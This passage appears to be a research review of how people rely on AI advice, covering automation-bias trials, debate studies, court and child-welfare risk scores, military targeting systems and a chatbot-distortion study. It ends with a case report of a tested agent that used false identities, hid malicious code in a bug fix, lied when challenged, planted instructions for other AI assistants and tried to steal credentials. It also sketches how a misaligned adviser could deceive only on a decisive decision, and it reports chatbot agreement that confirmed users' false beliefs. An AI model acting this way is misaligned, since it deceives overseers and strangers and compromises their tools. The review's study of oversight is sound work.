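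In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a national security task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an adversary. Participants gave a first answer, received a suggestion from a human or an AI, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Participants also relied on advice more when the task was harder or when the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. Because the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, rather than officers using radar within a chain of command, the experiment is better evidence about who over-relies on AI than about how often armed forces do.

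### Good advice that people reject

People also ignore AI advice that would have helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and left others with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model gained little of that advantage, either because they rejected its advice or didn't ask for it in a useful way.

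The lung pathology figures show the same pattern. The pathologists' final diagnosis was correct in 4,804 readings, and the AI was wrong in 26 of those. The AI was right in 5,144 readings, so in 366 readings it was right and the pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong. Pathologists failed to use good advice about 30 times as often as they gave up a correct diagnosis because of bad advice.

Some writers conclude that people should leave the decision to the AI. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that where AI alone is consistently better than people, it is also better than people and AI together. This may well be true when the advice is honest. But the comparison assumes that the AI's future errors will resemble its errors in the trial, which is not a safe assumption if the AI is misaligned or compromised.

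Protection against bad advice depends on how much more often people reject wrong advice than right advice. A manager who refused one recommendation in five at random would stop a fifth of the bad ones, but also a fifth of the good ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they looked up and 7.3% of the right ones, a difference of 13 points. With money and feedback, the difference was about 34 points. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals followed fair and discriminatory AI equally often.

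### What people learn from an adviser's record

An official who works with the same adviser for months might learn how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on university students, using questions about science, logic and probability. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In three of the four experiments the adviser was always an AI, which argued for answers the researchers had assigned. For the first four questions, it always argued for the correct answer in one group and for the wrong answer in another. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. Only half the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

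| Participants on the fifth question | Adopted the answer of an adviser that had been right four times | Adopted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the adviser's influence (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). With feedback, participants became much more careful, but the adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when people received evidence of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected the AI to earn trust gradually.

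Feedback this quick and clear is rare outside a laboratory. If the duty manager blacks out a district and no transformer fails, she cannot tell whether she stopped an intruder or cut off 40,000 homes for nothing. An adviser that always recommended blackouts could build a long record that nobody can fault.

The students detected some errors without feedback. When they felt confident about their first question, before the adviser had a track record, its true claims persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it, and its false claims persuaded 57%. When they felt unsure, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. People mostly consult advisers about subjects they don't know, where they are less likely to catch errors.

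Participants were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. The adviser that was always wrong had been instructed to mislead them, but with feedback they rated it almost as high for having made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as for having instructions to mislead them (5.9). A manager in the same position would know that something was wrong, but not whether to order better training data or look for an intruder.

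Among participants who were confident and correct, 42% switched to the AI's wrong answer when they could discuss the question with it, compared with 17% when it could state only which answer it considered correct. Limiting an adviser to a bare conclusion, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle does, therefore removes some of its influence, but it also prevents an honest adviser from explaining its answer.

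### Deciding first, giving reasons and reading explanations

In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Dolan (2026) reports Shaw's recommendation that people form their own answer before consulting an AI. Experiments partly support this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI advice with designs that made people think, such as asking for their decision before showing the advice or making them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people least liked the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

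A prior decision can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first therefore did not clearly help them reject wrong advice more often than right advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. So an organisation can make its staff decide first without giving up the benefits of good advice.

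Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments had answered before the adviser responded, yet many changed a correct answer in which they had 95% confidence on average. A prior judgement protects a decision-maker only if she still gives it weight once the adviser starts arguing. An organisation could help by recording the first judgement and sending any reversal to a second person.

Having to give reasons has a similar weakness. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants in an automated monitoring experiment made fewer errors of this kind when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, which gave them a reason to check the other instruments. Writing down a reason may not be enough, because an adviser that has just spent five minutes arguing for an answer has also supplied a reason to write down. Jones and colleagues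 asked for a reason with every revised answer, and without feedback people still adopted the bad adviser's answer 89% of the time when unsure. The experiment had no comparison group that gave no reasons, so the request may have helped a little.

Explanations have done little to help people catch wrong AI advice in these experiments, despite their appeal as a remedy. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases with AI predictions, some from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, although the images could have revealed the bias. *AI Consilium* describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree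 more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

An explanation can help people catch wrong advice if it makes checking the advice easier than doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) showed this with mazes. On hard mazes, people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation drew the route, which is easy to verify. Similarly, a manager can check an AI adviser's claim that "the crew on site has not answered its radio" by calling the crew, but she would have to take its word that "the pattern of log-ins is typical of an attack."

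A warning from outside the adviser may do more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's average accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tampered with the recommendations but not with the three models that rated them, so the result is encouraging for cases where only the adviser is compromised but provides little evidence about flaws that all the models share.

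Another approach is to show advice only when the AI is likely to be right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more cases of disease. A possible reason is that they took the lack of a warning as good news. It would be dangerous for the duty manager to interpret an adviser's silence the same way.

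### One adviser or two opponents

In theory, competing advisers can protect a decision-maker even when each is biased. Experiments on "debate" test whether people can use the competition. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges questions about a long story they could not read. In some sessions, two people who had the story argued for opposite answers. In others, a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after a consultant's argument.

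Michael and colleagues compared human with AI advocates and found signs that greater skill made debates more accurate but made single consultants more misleading. This matters if AI advisers keep getting better at arguing. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, likewise found that making AI debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. Instead of retraining the debaters, they selected the most persuasive of several draft arguments or had drafts revised after criticism. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates between AI models, compared with 60% without help.

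The models in both studies are old by 2026 standards. The task also made judging easier, because debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. These quotations worked like the unforgeable certificates in disclosure theory. But in a control room, both advisers might cite the same falsified sensor readings.

Later experiments have been less consistent. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 on which many held strong opinions. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single adviser. It helped less when people began with a mistaken view, with a gain of about 5% among sceptics and 15% among people with mainstream beliefs.

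Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to normal office conditions by telling participants that the AI was right most of the time. Showing participants arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that the human reviewers had probably known things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

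A rough calculation shows that debate can stop more errors without increasing the total number of right decisions. If an adviser is right in 95 of 100 two-way choices, a reviewer who rejects advice at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment stops one of the five errors but also rejects about 7 good recommendations, which leaves about 89 right decisions. If a second AI always argues the opposite case and the reviewer judges every debate with 88% accuracy, she stops four or five of the errors but rejects about 11 good recommendations, which leaves 88 right decisions. For routine payments, the debate is hardly worth holding. For strikes, or for blackouts that may cut off a hospital, stopping the rare error may be worth several unnecessary refusals, provided that refusing is safe.

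### An adviser that chooses its moment

In all these trials, the researchers chose which advice would be wrong, usually at random or by a fixed plan, and the wrong share ranged from about a third to all of it. A misaligned adviser could instead give good advice for years and deceive people only once, on the decision that mattered to its goals.

Jones and colleagues' results suggest how well this might work. After arguing for the right answer four times, an adviser argued for a wrong one and persuaded 96% of unsure participants who had received feedback. Among participants who were confident and correct, it persuaded 67% of those with feedback and 38% of those without. Feedback helps people notice when an adviser is often wrong, but it also increases their trust in one that has been right so far. A company that carefully checks its adviser's routine recommendations may therefore be giving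 its managers good reason to believe a wrong recommendation on an important decision.

The adviser could also choose which questions to mislead people on. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of participants on questions where they were unsure and 48% where they were confident. An average of the two figures would describe an adviser whose errors occur at random. A system that talks to the manager every day can probably tell which subjects she is unsure about, and would need to mislead her only on those.

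Researchers also have to know that a planted error is an error. They put a wrong diagnosis into a case with an established answer, and reviewers can find it because the file contains the evidence against it. An adviser that also decides what goes into the file can leave that evidence out.

The trials may exaggerate the danger in other ways. Participants usually had no colleague to ask and could not visit the patient or the substation. They could not dismiss the adviser after its first bad recommendation. An adviser waiting for one important decision also has to recognise it, predict how the decision-maker will respond and succeed at the first attempt.

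A closer experiment would give the AI a record of each person's past decisions and an outcome to bring about, and let it choose one question in a hundred on which to mislead them. The researchers would have to measure how often people caught the AI on that question, because its correct answers to the other 99 would be part of the deception.

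## Observation of advice in use: courts, welfare offices, armed forces and chatbots

Participants in the experiments on wrong advice had little at stake and usually nobody to ask. Officials can consult colleagues and other records, they are responsible for the results of their decisions, and some have worked with computer-generated advice for more than a decade. But researchers cannot plant errors in real cases, so they seldom know which advice was wrong.

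The longest records come from courts and child-welfare offices, where the advice is usually a risk score that a statistical model calculates from a person's file. These models are less persuasive than chatbots because they cannot respond to objections.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk assessment a mandatory part of that decision but let judges disregard the result. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, although the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly.

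The judges then gradually returned to their old habits, and more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). It also reports that nobody oversees how judges use the scores or penalises them for ignoring the results. The judges kept real authority over bail because they were entitled to ignore the advice and faced no consequences for doing so.

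It is harder to say whether the judges were wise to ignore the advice. Missed court dates and crime before trial had risen along with releases, so judges may have had good reason to return to their earlier practice. They may also have feared being blamed if someone they released committed a crime. Comparing decisions before and after the law cannot distinguish these motives, and the law also changed other parts of criminal justice.

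Albright came closer to separating the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it by comparing Kentucky defendants with identical risk scores, only some of whom were explicitly recommended for lenient bail. The recommendation added no information about the defendant beyond the score, yet it still made judges more lenient. It also widened the gap between how often Black and white defendants received lenient bail, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. An earlier version of this research found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

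Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk assessment tools depend crucially on how judges use them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who has already decided on detention can mention a high score and leave out a low one. The court record would then show her agreeing with the scores she cited, even though they had not affected her decisions.

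### Child-welfare scores with a fault in them

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide whether each report, or "referral", needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimated the risk to the children on a scale from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the referral as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

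The county later discovered that the tool had sometimes displayed the wrong score because some database queries had been returning zeros in place of real information about a family. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault gave them a rare chance to study known errors in real decisions, because no ethics committee would have let researchers introduce such errors deliberately.

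Staff did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of referrals, probably because the county investigates as many as it can afford, but they chose different ones. Among referrals that deserved the "mandatory" mark, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But staff did not follow the scores blindly, as referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15 illustrate.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Referrals investigated | Investigated referrals in which the county then opened a case |
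|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Instead, they investigated the underestimated referrals about twice as often, and the social workers who visited those families were more likely to find that they needed help. The social workers' findings matter because a corrected score is still only a model's estimate. They are incomplete, though, because nobody knows what social workers would have found in the referrals that staff turned away.

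Staff were less successful with scores that were too high, which they treated much like correct scores except at the top of the scale. They declined 34% of all referrals marked "mandatory" and 43% of those marked "mandatory" by mistake, so they investigated 57% of the mistaken ones. They would have investigated some of these without the mark, so the 57% doesn't measure how many people the tool misled.

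### What else the staff could see

The hotline staff had heard the call, which was not an input to the tool. They could also open the county's records, which the fault had not affected. If the tool counted a family's earlier referrals as zero, a worker could look up the file and find six. The call and the file might lead her to a better decision even if she didn't suspect the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that staff weighed other information, but not necessarily that they noticed an error. Nobody at the hotline appears to have worked out from the odd scores that the software was faulty.

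The second premise of the argument about AI advisers, that the adviser controls much of what reaches the decision-maker, was false at this hotline, where the tool contributed one number. An AI adviser that transcribed the call, summarised the family's records and recommended a decision would control all three sources that staff checked against one another. The same fault in the records would distort both the summary and the score, and a worker who read only the summary would have nothing to compare it with.

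De-Arteaga and colleagues mention two other circumstances that may have helped. The staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw files, and the tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, but it might equally have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the files. The study cannot show how much each circumstance contributed, because all of them were present throughout.

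The fault was also accidental, so it occurred regardless of how much a wrong decision would matter or whether other evidence would contradict the score. An attacker could alter the records as well as the score, or choose families the caller knew little about.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe similar research on judges in Maryland, where officials had miscalculated some recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low but discount those that were too high. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff were better at correcting scores that were too low. A faulty adviser may therefore have more influence in one direction than the other, and the direction can differ by workplace.

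### Thousands of targets, seconds each

Hotline staff had time to open a file, but military targeting can involve too many cases for even that. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli military had used an AI system of that name to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024), and at one point its list of potential targets contained as many as 37,000 people. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

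These widely repeated figures all come from Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, according to a later +972 Magazine article, and he did not name them. Longreads (2024) quotes his account and Democracy Now! interviewed him, so neither independently confirms the figures. Fortune says it could not verify the claims. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own practice. The 37,000 figure is the number of people on the list at its longest, not the number the military attacked.

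The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claim. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its statement that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that its analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In its full response to The Guardian, the IDF says that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives and follows the rules of proportionality.

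A gap between orders and practice may explain part of this disagreement, since an army can require an independent examination that officers then complete in 20 seconds. But the two sides also contradict each other about the orders. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone, or to examine the raw intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge such reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

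If the figures are right, one officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to review the list. At ten minutes per name, the review would take about three years. Commanders who want the whole list reviewed quickly must therefore add many reviewers or accept very short reviews.

What the check examines matters as much as how long it takes. Officers reportedly knew that the system was right about 90% of the time, which would mean some 3,700 mistakes in a list of 37,000. Fortune reports that the data behind the system included some civil defence workers. If the system wrongly marked a male rescue worker as a militant, confirming that he was a man could not reveal the mistake. In the theoretical example, this corresponds to an officer who examines every recommended software change but catches almost none of the errors.

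Abraham's account, even if true in every detail, doesn't show that Lavender steered the officers. According to his sources, the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Commanders may have already wanted more strikes and used the system because it supplied targets, in which case the aim was theirs. Testimony about short reviews isn't enough to distinguish an AI's influence from a human policy of checking very little. It does suggest that a compromised system would meet little resistance under such a policy, because officers who don't examine the reasons for a choice can't notice when those reasons change.

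The military has been more open about another system, the Gospel, which identifies buildings and other sites. By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's statement that AI had helped select many of them. The military says the system reduces civilian casualties. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report in which a former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory". The 22,000 figure counts all targets struck, so it doesn't show how many the Gospel proposed or how long anyone spent reviewing its proposals.

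The best-known figure for the American system, Maven, comes from a user who was praising it. *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, quotes a US Army targeting officer's estimate that he can approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. A senior technology official at US Central Command told Manson that a person checks every step that involves AI. Both statements can be true, because a person can check every step and still spend only 45 seconds on each target.

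If an officer used to spend 75 seconds finding images and reports in different programs, and Maven now puts them on one screen, he may decide faster while deliberating as long as before. He may also be faster because he has stopped looking for evidence against the target. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know what he looked at and how often he refused wrong proposals, and neither military has published this data.

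### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Most people who take advice from an AI do so in private, which leaves no court file or strike record, but the companies that run chatbots can see those conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working for Anthropic when they did the study, and for privacy they had Claude models read and rate the conversations.

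They looked for ways a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make judgements that did not reflect their own values, or take actions they would not stand by. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

| Type of distortion | In the forest example | Conversations with signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI leads the person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland | 0.048% |
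| Value judgement | The person knows the facts but adopts the AI's view that the economy matters more | None found |
| Action | The person wants to protect the forest, but the AI drafts a public comment that misstates this | 0.018% |

The main measurements are of the potential for distortion, because a researcher cannot tell whether an action went against someone's values without knowing those values, and a transcript rarely reveals them. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about an illness. The doctor could harm the patient's interests, but most doctors use this position to help.

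Severe potential for distortion of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential for each of the other two types was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

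The signs of actual distortion in the table come from people who mentioned it in the same conversation. Some said they had sent a message the AI had written and regretted it at once. Others acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed, and most still believed them. People who regretted a decision later, or never realised that they had a false belief, would usually go uncounted, so the true rates are probably higher.

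In most of the conversations with potential for reality distortion, users brought a false belief and asked for confirmation, the AI agreed emphatically, and the users built further on its agreement. The AI did not often invent false claims outright. Such agreement differs from steering people towards an aim of the AI's own, but it could still harm decisions. A duty manager who already suspects an intrusion would become more certain of it without learning anything new.

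The researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential increased, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. People discussed relationships and similar subjects more often as the year went on, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New models are one possible explanation, since Anthropic had released some shortly before the sharp increase, and the share then kept rising gradually for months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the AI, or a different group of people may have begun to leave ratings, and it is not possible to distinguish between these explanations using the data.

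Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief also received a larger share. Ratings were below average only where there were signs of actual distortion in the user's actions or value judgements, which often included an expression of regret. A company that relied on ratings to find bad advice would therefore tend to miss the cases in which the user had believed it.

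Such ratings can also influence later models, because developers train AI systems partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a "preference model", which scores draft replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an AI to take over a person's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and selected among them by the preference model's scores. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of replies that took over the person's judgement, so training of this kind would leave that share roughly unchanged.

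The study is less informative about advice to officials. It covered one company's consumer service, and a first filter removed conversations that looked purely technical, so a wrong recommendation about a substation might never have reached the classifier. The researchers also examined each conversation separately. A slight bias towards one supplier or policy would look harmless in every transcript and become visible only in a comparison of thousands of answers to similar questions. Good help and undue influence can also produce identical transcripts. A person who sends the AI's draft unchanged may have surrendered her judgement, or she may have received exactly the letter she wanted.

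The ratings are approximate. The classifier came within one level of human raters in over 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so rating a moderate case as severe would still count as accurate.

### A president, a ministry and a shortage of reviewers

Some leaders now volunteer that they consult chatbots. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, faced criticism in 2026 for inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a Cabinet meeting, which opponents said could undermine the bodies' independence. He replied on social media that he had checked the matter with Google's Gemini, which caused another outcry, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Before taking office, he had said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis.

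Lee cited Gemini to defend an invitation that critics were already attacking, so the AI may have had no part in the decision to invite, just as a judge may cite a risk score after making up her mind. His earlier remark about ChatGPT is more relevant to real authority because it concerns where he got his information, but it is only his own description, and he didn't say which decisions the information affected or whether an aide checked it.

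Lee shared one protection with Weber's constitutional king, who could hear public criticism of his experts. Koreans could object to Gemini's role because Lee announced it. An official who asks the same question privately and presents the answer as her own view receives no such criticism.

Government offices now commonly use chatbots. An official at the US State Department estimates that its chatbot, StateChat, saves each person about two hours a week, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. The estimate doesn't cover what staff used to do in those two hours, which might have been formatting documents or reading the cables that the chatbot now summarises.

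The article focuses on Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture. He told a conference that after staff and budget cuts the department lacked the resources to keep a person in the loop for AI tasks, and called the practice "untenable". He would still restrict AI agents, giving them minimal privileges and letting them work without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and monitored the tools continuously.

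He proposes replacing human approval of each action with technical limits on what the system can reach. These limits may be the better safeguard for routine network maintenance, since a tired reviewer who approves everything adds little protection. They work less well for advice, because a system can recommend the wrong policy without any special privileges. At the same conference, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection defended keeping people in the loop. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, said the government lacked enough oversight or ability to understand what the technology was doing.

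These remarks come from individual officials, so they cannot establish how many agencies have reduced human review. But they show how a limit on an AI's authority can fail even if the AI persuades no one. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded principal learns less about each project and overrules her agent less often. If an agency loses half its reviewers while the number of recommendations stays the same, the remaining staff are overloaded in the same way, whatever the AI is like.

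Companies that sell AI also publish surveys in which executives say how far they trust its advice or whether they would change a decision because of it. These surveys are weak evidence, because the sellers benefit if people believe that everyone else already relies on such products, and executives who want to appear modern have a reason to say that they do. Even an honest answer describes only what an executive thinks she would do. A survey that found executives often changing their plans on an AI's advice would also need to establish whether the new plans were better.

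### Losing the ability to decide alone

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could correct the tool because they had done the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after its introduction would do as well. A hospital study has since tested whether experienced people lose skill after an AI begins to help them.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four centres in Poland that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI afterwards, and the study compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced.

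| Examinations | Patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% |

The doctors were experienced, and the decline of six percentage points appeared within three months. If the decline reflects a loss of skill, they may have relied on the AI to direct their attention and searched less actively without it. The detection rate with the AI was about 25%, higher than without it in the same period but no higher than the doctors had achieved alone before they started using it. A hospital that compared only the two later rates would conclude that the AI helped, and would miss the possibility that it was making up for a decline it had caused.

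The decline may have causes other than a loss of skill. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The centres also performed more colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. A comparison group of doctors who never used the AI would have helped separate these effects from a loss of skill. The study also did not follow the doctors for long enough to show whether the decline would continue or they would recover after a few weeks without the system.

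The finding also concerns the skill of looking for something on a screen, which may fade faster than the ability to judge a family's history or plan a shutdown. *Who's in Charge?* notes that losing the ability to navigate by the stars does little harm to someone who has satellite navigation, but losing a skill people need to perceive their situation accurately is harmful. For the duty manager, that skill is recognising an intrusion from the raw logs. She may never miss that skill if the adviser is honest, but if someone has tampered with the adviser, the raw logs may be the only place where she could find out.

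Acceptance rates would not show such a loss, because a manager who can no longer read the logs accepts the advice just as one who reads them and agrees does. To detect it, the company would have to make her handle some alarms without the adviser and compare her results with those from earlier years. The Polish centres could detect their decline only because doctors still performed some examinations without the AI.

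## Case reports: pressure on human approvers and falsified information

Researchers who observe people using AI advice mostly see accidental faults or no known faults. Case reports cover events that researchers could not ethically arrange. In one case, an AI agent deceived strangers to get its work approved. In others, people with full authority acted on false information. The cases are few and some involve no AI, but each report describes what the people in charge were able to check.

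### An agent that needed a stranger's approval

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it was testing seven models as agents, which work through a task over many steps without a person directing them. Each agent had to break into a simulated company network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent approached the task.

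The agent ran on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. It searched the public internet for terms from the exercise and found a real open-source program, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The match was a coincidence, but the agent concluded that a computer inside the simulated network would install the program's next version, so malicious code in that version would let the agent in.

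The agent could propose changes to the program, but only the maintainer, the developer who runs the project, had the right to accept them. The agent researched the people behind the project, created false identities and submitted a working bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. When a member of the public warned that the change was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Under a second false identity, the agent then posed as an ordinary user and commented that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, which includes a plan to delay this comment so that it would look independent. The maintainer refused the change.

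The agent also sent the project's developers messages under invented names, hid instructions where their AI coding assistants might read them, and left other AI agents a forged notice that the change already had approval. It was trying to compromise the maintainer's AI advisers as well as persuade the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it also tried to steal login details that would have let it accept the change itself.

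AISI reviewed every run of the test and counted the actions that went beyond what it had sanctioned.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 122 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's effort, sustained for about 34 hours, and some were purely technical, so the figures do not mean that AI agents tried to deceive people 19 times. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions, so the figures also do not show that one is several times worse than the other.

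The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. *UK Cyber Test* (Gooding, 2026) reports that in the two most serious runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended way into the network, so the task looked impossible without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks the mistake contributed to the agents' behaviour but does not fully explain it, since some agents crossed the limits even with correct instructions.

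### Loopholes or misalignment

Security expert Bruce Schneier read the instructions and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he compares the models to a genie that grants a carelessly worded wish. AISI had given the agent its final goal, but had not intended the intermediate aim of getting malicious code into a stranger's program. This distinction makes no difference to the maintainer, but it matters for prevention, because better wording would solve the problem if the wording had caused it.

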